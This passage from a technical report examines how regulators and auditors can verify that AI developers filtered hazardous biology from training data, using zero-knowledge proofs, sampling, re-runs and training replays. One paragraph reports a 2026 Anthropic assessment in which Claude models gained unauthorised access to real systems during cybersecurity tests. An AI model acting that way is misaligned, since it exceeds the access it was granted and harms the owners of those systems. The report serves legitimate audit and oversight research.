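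Sizes can also reveal information. *Vega* (Kaviani and Setty, 2026) describes a system for proving facts from digital driving licences, such as that the holder is over 18. A circuit that hashes a document needs one section for each 64-byte block, so the size of the circuit reveals the length of the document. *Vega* therefore builds every circuit for the longest document allowed, for example 2,048 bytes. The circuit computes all 32 intermediate hashes and uses a secret index to select the one at which the real document ends. A developer could hide the size of its corpus in the same way, but it would have to prove the empty blocks too. The length of the proof can also reveal information, so Song pads FlashProve-Next's proofs to exactly 8 MiB.

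The prover's hardware is another source of leaks. Jolt's proving time, memory use and power consumption may vary with the private input, and its manual warns against running the prover on secret data where an adversary could observe these variations. An auditor stationed in the developer's data centre might be able to observe them.

Zero knowledge also does not limit what the answers themselves reveal. Suppose a developer proves that its filter removed 50,000,000 documents, then adds one document to the corpus and proves that the filter removed 50,000,001. The verifier now knows that the filter removed the new document, even though both proofs hid their witnesses perfectly.

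### What the sumcheck example gives away

In the earlier sumcheck example, the secret numbers were 0, 2, 1 and 6, and the verifier needed to learn only their total, 9. The prover's first message, 7X + 1, also reveals two partial sums. At X = 0 it equals 1, the sum of the first and third numbers, and at X = 1 it equals 8, the sum of the second and fourth.

The second message, 16X + 10, gives the verifier two more equations:

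−4 × (first number) + 5 × (second number) = 10

−4 × (third number) + 5 × (fourth number) = 26

If the verifier knows that the secret numbers are small, non-negative whole numbers, it can now find all four. The first number must be 0 or 1, because it and the third add up to 1. If it were 1, the second would be 14/5, which is not a whole number. So the first is 0, which makes the second 2, the third 1 and the fourth 6.

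A long list reveals much less in proportion to its length, since a list of 2ⁿ numbers produces only *n* messages. Even so, partial sums can be informative. Chiesa, Forbes and Spooner (2017) point out in *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* that the verifier may not have been able to compute these sums itself. If the list held a 1 for each document the filter removed and a 0 for each one it kept, the first message would show how many documents the filter removed from each half of the corpus.

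### Adding a random polynomial

Chiesa, Forbes and Spooner hide the partial sums by adding a random polynomial to the secret polynomial *g*. In the version that *zkComposer* uses, the prover picks a random polynomial *k*, commits to it and states its total, *K*. The verifier then picks a random number ρ, and the two run sumcheck on *g* + ρ*k*. If the secret numbers add up to *H*, the new total should be *H* + ρ*K*.

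Suppose the prover picks k(x₁, x₂) = 3 + 4x₁ + 9x₂. Its values at the four points are 3, 7, 12 and 16, so *K* is 38. If the verifier picks ρ = 2, the masked total is 9 + 2 × 38 = 85.

1. The prover sends 23X + 31. Its values at 0 and 1 are 31 and 54, which add up to 85.
2. The verifier picks the challenge 5, which gives 146. The prover sends 34X + 56, whose values at 0 and 1 are 56 and 90. They add up to 146.
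3. The verifier picks the challenge 7, which gives 294. The prover opens its commitment to show that k(5, 7) = 86. The verifier subtracts 2 × 86 and gets 122, the correct value of g(5, 7).

The 31 in the first message is the secret partial sum, 1, plus twice a random number that only the prover knows. In arithmetic modulo a prime, every way of splitting 85 into two parts is equally likely, whatever the secret numbers are. The verifier must choose ρ after the prover has stated *K*, because a prover that already knew ρ could offset a false total with a false *K*.

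The verifier still learns one secret value, the 122. The prover can disguise it by adding a term to g, such as *s*·x₁(x₁ − 1), where *s* is random. This term is zero whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so the four numbers and their total stay the same. But at (5, 7) the value becomes 122 + 20*s*, which is random.

The disguise fails if the challenge for x₁ is 0 or 1. A dishonest auditor that could choose the challenges might ask for the value at (1, 0) and receive the second secret number. In *Succinct Zero-knowledge Proofs from One-way Functions*, Florentz-Konopnicki and Rothblum (2025) analyse a related method in which the prover pads the witness with a few random entries. They show that this hides the revealed values for most challenges, and that the prover can easily recognize the exceptions and refuse to answer them.

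The prover also has to protect the data from the commitment's spot checks, because each one reveals a number from the encoded data. Haböck and Kindi's rule of thumb is to mix in at least as many random numbers as the verifier will see. In their simplest case, 150 spot checks and one value that counts as four numbers would require 154 random numbers for each column of data. A column may hold a million entries, so the random numbers add very little.

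The details are hard to get right. As the prover repeatedly merges a table to half its length, the random part shrinks with the data, and by the last round it may no longer mask what the verifier sees. The prover therefore has to add another full-length random polynomial before the merging starts. Haböck and Kindi found gaps in how three provers, Plonky2, RISC Zero and Triton VM, handled zero knowledge, and in an earlier paper of Haböck's. The developers of all three provers have since fixed the gaps in their code.

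### Committing to the messages

Instead of disguising its messages, the prover can lock each one in a commitment. Jolt uses Pedersen commitments for this. They need two public elements, *P* and *Q*, of a mathematical group in which it is easy to raise an element to a power but infeasible to work out which power someone used. To commit to a number *m*, the prover picks a random *r* and sends

C(m, r) = PᵐQʳ.

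Every possible *m* has some *r* that gives the same commitment, so the commitment reveals nothing about *m*. It is also binding, because the prover cannot feasibly find a second pair of *m* and *r* that gives the same commitment.

Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so the verifier can check some sums without opening the individual commitments. In the sumcheck example, the prover would commit to the two coefficients of 7X + 1. The values of this line at 0 and 1 add to 7 + 2 × 1, so the verifier computes C(7, r₁) × C(1, r₂)², which is a commitment to 9. The prover then reveals r₁ + 2r₂, which lets the verifier confirm the total of 9 without learning the 7 or the 1.

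Pedersen commitments don't let the verifier directly multiply two hidden numbers, which it needs to do at the end of a check on a matrix product. Hyrax, a 2017 proof system, uses a small extra proof for each multiplication the verifier would have done. a16z crypto describes this approach as not particularly simple or efficient.

### NovaBlindFold

Jolt uses a newer method called NovaBlindFold, which handles all the verifier's checks together. a16z crypto's *Zero Knowledge*, the page of the Jolt manual on this method, sets out the steps:

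1. The prover runs sumcheck as usual but sends only commitments to its messages. It computes the challenges by hashing the commitments.
2. The prover and verifier each write the checks that the verifier would have made as a list of equations. The hidden messages are a solution to these equations.
3. The prover makes up a random solution to a looser version of the same equations and commits to it.
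4. The prover "folds" the two solutions together, using a new random challenge, and shows that the result is correct.

A single equation can illustrate folding. Suppose the verifier wants to check that x × y = z, and the hidden solution is 3 × 4 = 12. The looser equation is x × y = u × z + e, which the hidden solution satisfies with u = 1 and e = 0. The prover makes up another solution to the looser equation, 10 × 2 = 5 × 6 − 10.

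If the challenge is 2, the prover adds twice each made-up number to the corresponding hidden one and gets x = 23, y = 8, z = 24 and u = 11. The folded equation holds if *e* is −80, because 23 × 8 = 184 and 11 × 24 − 80 = 184. The prover cannot pick an *e* that fits, because before it sees the challenge it must commit to one more number, here −20, which fixes *e*: 2 × (−20) + 2² × (−10) = −80.

The 23 is the secret 3 plus twice a number that the verifier does not know, so it reveals nothing about the 3. The folded solution is therefore safe to publish. To save space, Jolt instead sends a short proof that the folded solution is correct. This proof does not need to be zero-knowledge, because the folded solution reveals nothing secret.

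An earlier form of the method folded the whole witness with a random one. Kaviani and Setty estimate that committing to the random witness would take orders of magnitude more computation than committing to their own. Most numbers in their witness were single bits or bytes, which are quick to commit to, while the random witness consisted of full-sized numbers. The tokens of a corpus are also small numbers, so a proof of filtering would have the same problem.

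Kaviani and Setty improved the method by folding only the verifier's checks. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the computation's size, so the checks for a computation with a million or more equations take only a few hundred equations.

### Wrapping one proof inside another

Wrapping works with almost any prover. The developer makes an ordinary proof, keeps it private, and then uses a second, zero-knowledge system to prove that it has a proof the verifier would accept. The verifier sees only the outer proof, so whatever the inner proof reveals stays with the developer.

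The outer proof can also be very small. *Prezta* (2026), a system for checking access permissions, uses RISC Zero. Adding an outer proof system called Groth16 could shrink Prezta's proofs to 256 bytes, but proving would take longer.

a16z crypto calls wrapping computationally costly and notes that it often brings in a trusted setup. This is a ceremony in which several parties jointly generate the system's public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who obtained all the secrets could forge proofs, so users have to trust that at least one participant destroyed its share. With Groth16, each new circuit needs its own setup, so a developer that fixed a bug in its filter circuit would have to repeat the ceremony. Kaviani and Setty measured the setup for Crescent, a credential system that uses Groth16, at 106 seconds, and its proving key takes up 711 MB. Vega, which needs no trusted setup,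 prepares its keys in 51 milliseconds, and the proving key takes up 464 kB.

For the filter in the running example, wrapping might add little overhead, because the developer would have to merge its proofs into one anyway and only the last proof in the chain has to be zero-knowledge. Kaviani and Setty similarly say that the older, less efficient form of NovaBlindFold adds negligible overhead if the prover applies it once, after folding many steps together.

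### Fingerprints that confirm a guess

Even if the proof hides everything, the fingerprint of the developer's corpus can still reveal documents. An ordinary hash is binding, but the same text always produces the same hash, so it does not hide a text that someone can guess.

When the developer opens one path in its Merkle tree to show that a document belongs to the corpus, the path includes the hash of the neighbouring document. A rival with its own copy of the web can hash its pages and look for a match, which would confirm that the developer had that exact page. If the developer published the hashes of all its documents, the rival could check which of its pages were in the corpus.

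Adding randomness prevents this. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Sublinear Space* (2025) contrasts commitments without hiding, which are always the same for the same data, with hiding commitments, which include a random number that makes the result look random. With hashes, the developer can add a long random string, called a salt, to each document before hashing it, so that a rival that does not know the salt cannot test a guess.

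Under the international standard for digital driving licences, the issuer salts each field before hashing it, and the holder reveals a field together with its salt. Without the salt, a date of birth could be recovered from its hash, because there are only about 40,000 plausible dates and a computer could hash them all almost instantly. Kaviani and Setty note that the salted hash stays the same every time the holder presents it, so different services could use it to recognise the same person. For a corpus this would be an advantage, because a regulator wants to know that two proofs concern the same data.

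Salts add almost no overhead. An average document in the running example has about 4 KB of text, or 63 hash blocks, and a salt adds at most one more. The developer can generate all the salts from a single secret key. Salting makes sense even if the auditor is allowed to read the corpus, since the fingerprint may later reach people who aren't allowed to read it.

### How much an ordinary proof can reveal

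A proof cannot reveal more bits than it contains, so a short proof can reveal only a small part of a large corpus. Thaler and Zhu, in *Jolt*, put the size of Jolt's proofs at about 200 KB in late 2024. The corpus in the running example is about 4 TB, so a single proof of that size for the whole filtering run could reveal at most one part in 20 million, or as much data as 50 average documents. Even the 4.1 MB final proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* would be only a millionth of the size of the corpus.

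The limit doesn't help when each proof covers only a little text. A FlashProve proof is 18.78 MB, about 4,700 times the size of a 4 KB document. FlashProve masks its data, but an unmasked proof of that size could contain the whole document.

Leaks also add up when many proofs use the same secret. Solberg estimates that a version of Sable that kept opening the same commitment to a closed model's weights would reveal them after about 20,000 proofs, and therefore recommends the current system only for models whose weights are already public. A developer that proved its filter in pieces of 4,096 tokens would need about 24 million proofs, more than 1,000 times Solberg's estimate. The filter's classifier is also much smaller than the models Solberg tested, so its weights would probably be revealed after fewer proofs. Merging the proofs would solve this, because the auditor would see only the final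 proof, and the leak could not exceed that proof's length.

Even one leaked bit can reveal something the developer most wants to protect, such as whether the corpus contains a particular customer's files. Small leaks are more dangerous when the verifier has outside knowledge. If the verifier knows the whole corpus except one token, and the proof reveals one value of the corpus polynomial, the verifier can subtract the known part and solve for the missing token. In Sable, one such value has about 124 bits, which is in principle enough to determine several unknown tokens, or a 15-character password in an otherwise public file.

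The size limit therefore suits a developer that mainly fears losing its corpus to a competitor. If the developer has promised to keep particular records confidential, it needs zero knowledge or a verifier it can trust with those records.

### What zero knowledge costs in practice

The best way to measure the overhead of zero knowledge is to run the same prover with and without it. Jolt comes closest to this comparison. When a16z crypto added NovaBlindFold to it in 2026, proofs grew by about 3 KB, with "essentially no increase in prover time". Proofs grew so little partly because one commitment can stand for several numbers. Replacing the sumcheck messages with commitments therefore shortened the proof, which nearly offset the extra data needed to check them.

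a16z crypto develops Jolt and gives no detailed timings, but the result fits the design, because the prover folds only a few hundred equations. It also helps that Jolt's other work is so large. In August 2025, according to a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*, the prover did just under 100,000 times as much work as running the program.

Haböck and Kindi calculated, but did not measure, how much work zero knowledge adds for a STARK prover. For a computation of *N* steps, it multiplies the prover's arithmetic by between 1 + 1/log₂*N* and 1 + 4/(3 log₂*N*), depending on the settings. That is an increase of 5% to 7% for about a million steps (2²⁰) and 3% to 4% for about a billion (2³⁰). The work of hashing, which is a large part of the prover's total, stays about the same. ZKProof also describes the overhead of adding zero knowledge to a succinct proof as small.

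If the same 5% to 7% applied to the filter in the running example, zero knowledge would add about $650 to $12,000 to the estimated $13,000 to $175,000 cost of proving the classifier stage.

Comparisons between different systems are much less useful, because other design choices matter more. Song changed how FlashProve-Next handles lookups and openings and kept zero knowledge throughout. One group of openings alone took 149.8 MB in the old design, while the new proofs fit in 8 MiB.

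Zero-knowledge proofs that are not succinct do not suit a corpus of this size. Florentz-Konopnicki and Rothblum's zero-knowledge proofs are only slightly longer than the witness. They call these "succinct" because proofs that are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power are very unlikely to be shorter. Such a proof for the filter would be at least 4 TB. *Mystique* also gives up short proofs, to make the prover faster, and its live exchange convinces only the verifier that takes part.

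Zero knowledge limits the choice of software. Jolt can use either of two commitment methods, but according to a16z crypto, zero knowledge currently works with only one of them. A developer using Jolt that wants to hide its data therefore can't use the other, Akita, which relies on lattices, a kind of mathematics that cryptographers expect to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

### Two ways to give up zero knowledge

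If a regulator agrees to do without zero knowledge to make proofs more practical, the savings depend on what the developer leaves out. Keeping the same prover and only turning off the masking saves at most a few percent of the proving time. If the developer would otherwise have wrapped the proof in a second one just for secrecy, leaving out that step may save more and can avoid a trusted setup. In either case, the prover still has to commit to every intermediate value and prove every step.

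The prover still has to generate a proof when the verifier can see the data. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), the verifier receives the full witness along with a proof for each block of a small language model, and the prover still takes about 41 seconds per block. Each proof is under 19 KB and takes about 0.2 seconds to check.

Much larger savings are possible when the verifier's access to the data allows a different kind of check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares zkLLM with one such method on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof of 183 kB. In the lighter method, the prover uses hashes to commit to all the computation's intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds. The prover then opens the values along selected paths through the network, together with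 the weights that connect them, and the verifier recomputes those parts. The openings total about 3.4 MB.

The prover's work falls by a factor of more than 60,000, but giving up secrecy explains only part of this. The verifier also checks only a small sample of the computation, so the lighter method has to assume that a different neural network would produce noticeably different values in that sample. zkLLM doesn't need this assumption because its proof covers every step. For a filter, this difference matters most when a developer changes very little. A sample would probably reveal a different classifier, but it could easily miss a few dozen virology papers that the developer got past the correct one.

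## Checking the filter when the auditor can see the data

An auditor who can read the whole corpus can catch even a few dozen smuggled papers by running the filter again on every document. In the running example, the classifier stage again takes 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second finishes in about 56 hours, which costs about $140 at $2.50 an hour. Proving the same stage would cost an estimated $13,000 to $175,000.

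Real runs are slower. O'Brien and colleagues needed 2,900 processor-hours for about the same amount of arithmetic, which would cost about $7,200 at the same hourly price. They timed the whole run, so the processors may have spent much of that time waiting for text.

The keyword stage needs only ordinary processors, and the work splits easily among them. If one core can search 100 megabytes of text per second, a 64-core server can search the 4 TB corpus in about ten minutes.

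The auditor also has to hash the text to check that the developer supplied the corpus it committed to. At a gigabyte per second, this takes a little over an hour. If the input matches the fingerprint of the original corpus and the output matches the fingerprint of the retained corpus, the coverage and output statements are both true. The auditor should build the filter from its source code and run it on a machine that the developer does not control, because a doctored machine could print the expected fingerprint.

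### How many checkers make a proof worthwhile

A developer makes a proof once, and any number of auditors can check it, whereas each auditor who re-runs the filter must repeat the whole computation. With enough auditors, the proof therefore takes less computation overall.

Suppose that one run costs *R*, making the proof costs *P*, and checking the proof costs *V*. If *N* checkers each want to satisfy themselves, the proof is cheaper in total when

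N × R > P + N × V,

which means that *N* must be larger than P/(R − V). With the overhead of 72 that Pogorelec reports for FlashProve, *P* is 72*R*. If checking costs almost nothing, the proof saves money only with more than 72 independent checkers. If checking costs a tenth of a run, it takes more than 80. If checking costs more than a run, as it would with millions of unmerged proofs, no number of checkers is enough.

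Even if the regulators of all 27 EU member states insisted on separate runs, there would be well under 72 runs. They could also agree to rely on one auditor's run, so *N* counts only the checkers who refuse to trust each other's results.

The break-even point depends heavily on how efficiently the checkers run the filter. The earlier estimate for proving the classifier stage was 5,300 to 70,000 GPU-hours. A proof therefore breaks even at 95 to 1,250 checkers if each run takes an ideal 56 GPU-hours, but at 2 to 25 if each run is as slow as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

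Besides computing, an inspection also requires staff time, legal work and security arrangements. Suppose these cost $100,000 per visit. A $175,000 proof that made the visits unnecessary would pay for itself with two checkers. But someone still has to judge whether the filter works well, and an auditor who visits to do that can re-run the filter on the same trip. The visit then costs the same with or without the proof, so it cancels out of the inequality.

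### Checking a sample

A developer may be more willing to open its corpus if the auditor reads only a small part of it. How small that part can be depends on how rare the problem is.

Suppose the filter should have removed a fraction ε of the documents in the retained corpus. The auditor draws *k* of them at random and runs the filter on each. The probability that every draw misses the bad documents is

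(1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ exp(−εk).

To keep the probability of missing every bad document below δ, the auditor needs to draw about ln(1/δ)/ε documents at random, where ε is the fraction that are bad. If 1,000 documents in a billion are bad, ε is one in a million, and a 1% chance of missing them all requires about 4.6 million draws.

| Bad documents in a billion | Documents to draw for a 99% chance of finding one | Classifier time on one H100 |
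|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 460 | Under a second |
| 300,000 | 15,400 | 3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 4.6 million | 15 minutes |
| 25 | 168 million | 9 hours |

The last row assumes that the auditor never draws the same document twice, which matters when the sample is a large part of the corpus. To find a single bad document with 99% probability, the auditor would have to check 99% of the corpus, and checking all of it would take little more work.

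In the other rows, the size of the corpus hardly matters. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) applies the same formula to a company's records of what its AI models computed. If the company falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing the falsification, however many records the company keeps.

The auditor should also ask for each drawn document's path in the Merkle tree of the original corpus. A document that the developer added after filtering has no such path. The developer must commit to both corpora before it learns which documents the auditor will draw, just as a prover must commit before it learns the verifier's challenges.

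The less hazardous text it takes to do harm, the rarer the problem the auditor needs to be able to catch. *Deep Ignorance* gives a rough idea of how much text that is. O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo their filtering by training the finished models on biothreat-related text, and the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. In the running example, 300 million tokens would be 300,000 average documents, and the auditor would need about 15,400 draws to find one of them.

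The auditor should not treat that figure as a safe limit. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with 6.9 billion parameters, and a much larger model might learn more from the same text. Scientific papers are also longer than the average web page. If each paper had 10,000 tokens, 30,000 papers would contain 300 million tokens, and the auditor would need ten times as many draws. The auditor can avoid this by picking random positions in the text and checking the documents that contain them, which makes longer documents more likely to be selected.

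Sampling can also deter cheating that it would often miss. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* recommends it where repeated checks raise the chance of detection or where a prover that gets caught faces a penalty. For instance, if a check catches a cheat one time in five, a fine of more than four times the gain makes cheating unprofitable on average.

### Estimating a percentage

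Sometimes the auditor wants to know how common something is, such as what share of documents the filter flags. A bound that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the sample size. If the true share is *p* and the share in a random sample of *k* documents is *q*, then

Pr(|q − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2kt²).

The auditor therefore needs at most ln(2/δ)/(2t²) documents to be within *t* of the truth with probability 1 − δ. At δ = 1%, about 26,500 documents are enough to keep the error within one percentage point, and 2.6 million are enough to keep it within a tenth of a point.

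In the last phase of training in *Deep Ignorance*, the filter removed 4.96% of documents at the strict threshold and 2.02% at the loose one. To tell these apart from the percentage alone, an auditor would need an error below half the gap, or 1.47 points, which takes a sample of about 12,300 documents. The auditor would need far fewer if they ran the declared filter on each sampled document and compared the decisions. If the developer had declared one threshold and used the other, 2.94% of the decisions would be wrong, so about 157 documents would be enough to find a mistake.

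Estimates are more useful when there is no agreed answer to compare with. An expert might read a sample of the retained corpus to see how much hazardous material a correctly executed filter lets through. With 1,000 documents, Hoeffding's bound allows an error of about 5 percentage points, which is too coarse to measure rare material. But if the expert finds nothing hazardous in those 1,000, the detection formula gives a tighter upper limit of about 0.46% of the corpus, with 99% confidence, though that could still be 4.6 million documents in a corpus of a billion.

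### When two runs disagree

The auditor's run may differ from the developer's even if nobody cheated. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size (the number of texts it processes together). Cankaya found that differences in this order explain nearly all the apparent randomness in language models' outputs. When these conditions were fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The exception was software that adds the results from parallel parts of a calculation in the order they arrive. In these tests, only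 certain models with weights compressed to whole numbers used it.

Cankaya found that a 7-billion-parameter model's internal values differed by 1% to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of Nvidia's CUDA software. Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the hardware tested.

For a filter, these differences matter only near the threshold. Suppose rounding moves the classifier's scores by up to 1%. A document that scored 0.01045 in the developer's run could then score above the threshold of 0.0105 in the auditor's. If one in 10,000 of the 100 million documents that reach the classifier scores that close to the threshold, up to 10,000 decisions could differ. An auditor looking for 1,000 wrongly kept documents would then have to find them among up to 10,000 false alarms.

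The auditor can ignore disagreements where the score is very close to the threshold. A dishonest developer could hide little this way, because rounding error cannot explain keeping a virology paper that scores 0.9. The developer can also avoid the dispute by removing everything that scores above 0.0100 and claiming only that nothing in the retained corpus scores above 0.0105. The developer would lose a few harmless documents, but both runs would support the claim.

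Exact agreement is possible too if the developer keeps good records. Cankaya lists what a checker needs to know:

- the type of processor
- the exact weights, in the number format the developer used
- how the developer split the model across processors
- the versions of all software, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

Recording the batch size adds one whole number per step, and it may be unnecessary for long texts. Batch size stopped affecting Cankaya's results above about 4,000 tokens when models read a whole text at once, as a classifier does. Alternatively, a developer can use software whose results never depend on the batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for Thinking Machines Lab's version, while DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes its version's overhead as minimal. Even with a 20% loss, the 56-hour run would take only 14 hours longer.

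The auditor doesn't need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. For one of the two main kinds of block in a 4-billion-parameter model, its results matched those of four types of GPU to the last bit. Cankaya expects the imitation to take at least ten times as much work as the plain calculation. Based on Cankaya's figures, if someone adapted the program to the filter's classifier, one large server processor could probably check the sample of 4.6 million documents in about two and a half days.

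Changes to the filter can cause larger differences than any rounding error. If the developer retrained the classifier halfway through, added terms to the blocklist or changed how it splits long documents into chunks, a later version of the filter will give different decisions for many documents. The developer should therefore include the code, the blocklist and the classifier's weights in its commitment, along with the corpus. It can also save the classifier's scores, which an auditor can use to see whether a disagreement comes from rounding or from a different classifier. At four bytes each, 100 million scores take up 400 MB.

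A regulator that cannot re-run the filter on every document could have two parties do so and settle any dispute between them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* includes a protocol of this kind, called refereed delegation. Suppose the developer and an outside contractor each score the same 100 million documents and arrange the scores in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, the regulator compares the hashes one level down, follows a branch that differs, and repeats. After 27 rounds it reaches a single document with two different scores, and it only has to run the classifier on that document.

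### From the inspected corpus to the trained model

Re-running the filter does not establish the training statement, which is the claim that the developer trained the model on the retained corpus and nothing else. To check that claim by brute force, the auditor would have to retrain the model.

For a large model, that takes too much computing. At the same speed as before, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 6.9 million H100-hours and costs about $17 million. An auditor with 1,000 H100s would need more than nine months, so the auditor has to rely on commitments made before training and on checks of parts of the run.

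Before training starts, the developer commits to the retained corpus, the training code and the model's initial weights. It should also commit to the random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices, such as the order of the documents. A developer that could choose the seed afterwards might try many seeds until one made a forged training record look plausible.

In 2023, Choi and colleagues developed a way to verify such a commitment to the seed, along with the test based on brief overfitting. A checker with checkpoints can look for traces of overfitting in the order that the developer declared. In their experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known ones from earlier research on proving that a developer had trained a model. Such traces are evidence that the model was trained on the declared text, but by themselves they do not reveal extra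 text that the developer left off the record.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes replaying stretches of training between checkpoints, which can reveal training text from outside the retained corpus. The developer first commits to the checkpoints. The auditor then picks stretches at random and checks that their documents belong to the retained corpus.

Suppose the developer divides the run of 10²⁵ operations into 1,000 stretches. Replaying one takes about 6,900 processor-hours and costs around $17,000. If the developer used undeclared text in a tenth of the stretches, replaying 44 of them has a 99% chance of detecting it and costs about $760,000. But a run on 10 trillion tokens has 10 billion tokens in each stretch, so the developer could fit all 300 million tokens from the earlier example into one. Replaying 44 stretches would then have only a 4.4% chance of detecting them.

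A replay also has to reproduce the original result. Cankaya tested only models in use, and notes that training software more often adds up results in the order they arrive. DeepSeek already uses alternatives with a fixed order to make its training more stable and easier to reproduce.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists another unsolved problem with partial replays. A developer might design data or code that passes the replay but does something other than what it appears to do. For example, the developer might write harmless-looking documents that move the model's weights in the same direction as hazardous documents would. Nobody yet has a reliable test for such data.

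Replays also cover only the training that the developer declares. To find undeclared training, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declared work with the total that a data centre's chips could have done. The auditor can estimate that total from measurements such as power use. If the declared runs account for only 80% of it, the auditor should ask about the rest. A few billion tokens of extra training on a trained model would be much harder to spot this way, because it takes little computing.

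A succinct proof of the whole training run would cover every declared step, including those with the hidden text, but it would multiply the compute needed for training by about a thousand if the overheads for fine-tuning carried over. The developer could prove only randomly chosen steps, but an auditor with access to the data can replay the same steps with about a thousandth of the compute.

Even if the auditor checks the training thoroughly, the developer could deploy a different model. Pogorelec notes that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use. An auditor in the data centre can hash the weights on the machines that serve customers and compare the result with the hash of the final checkpoint. Anthropic designed FlashProve for people without that access.

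### Noticing what nobody asked about

A developer can prove only a statement that both sides wrote down beforehand. An auditor who reads the corpus can find things that nobody thought to include in the statement, such as virology lectures in a language the blocklist does not cover, or a folder of text written by an unfiltered model. The filter could let both through while running exactly as declared, and the proof would still be valid.

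Something similar happened at Anthropic in 2026, with test records instead of training data. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. The scan found three cases of a model gaining unauthorised access to real systems, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth case among them.

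A proof that Anthropic had scanned all 141,000 transcripts correctly would not have revealed the fourth case, because it was outside that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, much as a blocklist passes documents to a classifier. Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the first four.

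METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's safety claims with confidential access to the company's material. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out why it considers the risks from its models low and describes how it monitors their use inside the company. It left some material out of the public version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the internal version for METR. The reviewers saw only the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

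Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

A proof could not have replaced either review, because nobody has reduced the risk of catastrophe to a calculation that a developer could prove. An auditor can also question staff, some of whom would know if engineers had loaded a second corpus. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people took part and whether they can keep the secret.

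People can read very little of a corpus, which is the main argument against relying on human inspection. Someone who reads one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year can read 120,000 a year, so reading a billion would take more than 8,000 years. An auditor can have a language model read the documents, as Anthropic did with its transcripts, but then someone has to tell the model what to look for. People also have to choose where to look, and an auditor without a background in biology might not recognise a dangerous paper.

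Inspection also depends on judgment that outsiders cannot easily check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies rarely make structured claims about safety that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Filtering is a partial exception. There is a definite answer to whether the declared filter produced the retained corpus, and two auditors who re-run the filter with good records should agree on it. Whether the filter removes enough of the right documents is a matter of judgment, much closer to the questions Cotra has in mind, and a proof of execution does not settle it either.

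In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that the people making such judgments would be independent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff for the task and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR acknowledges these ties, which might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

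A cryptographic proof does not depend on the checker's friendships, and neither does a re-run that a second auditor can repeat. More staff and stricter conflict-of-interest rules could address some of the other criticisms. But Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. An auditor in that position can inspect the corpus only as long as the developer allows it, unless the law gives the auditor a right of access.

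## Whether regulators can inspect training data in confidence

The EU's AI Act comes closer to giving an auditor such a right than the California and Illinois laws do. The European Commission can demand access to a company's finished model and information about how the company filtered its training data. But the Act gives authorities "full access" to training data only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and those rules have little to do with filtering out dangerous biology.

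### What the EU can demand

The Act regulates large language models as "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the developers of these models.

Under Article 53, a developer must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list the large public datasets, describe the private ones, name the web crawlers and give the top 10% of scraped domains. Small companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The developer must also disclose whether it trained on its users' data. To protect trade secrets, the Commission asks for less detail about some sources than others. Recital 107 of the Act describes the summary as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

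Such a list reveals almost nothing about a filter. A scientific archive may hold thousands of harmless papers and a few dozen hazardous ones, and its domain would be on the list whether or not the filter removed the hazardous ones.

Authorities can get more information than the public can. Article 53 also requires technical documentation, which the developer must give to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Under Annex XI, this includes where the data came from, how many data points there are and how the developer selected them (the annex gives filtering as an example). A developer that removes hazardous biology therefore has to describe its filter. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duty unless their model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk.

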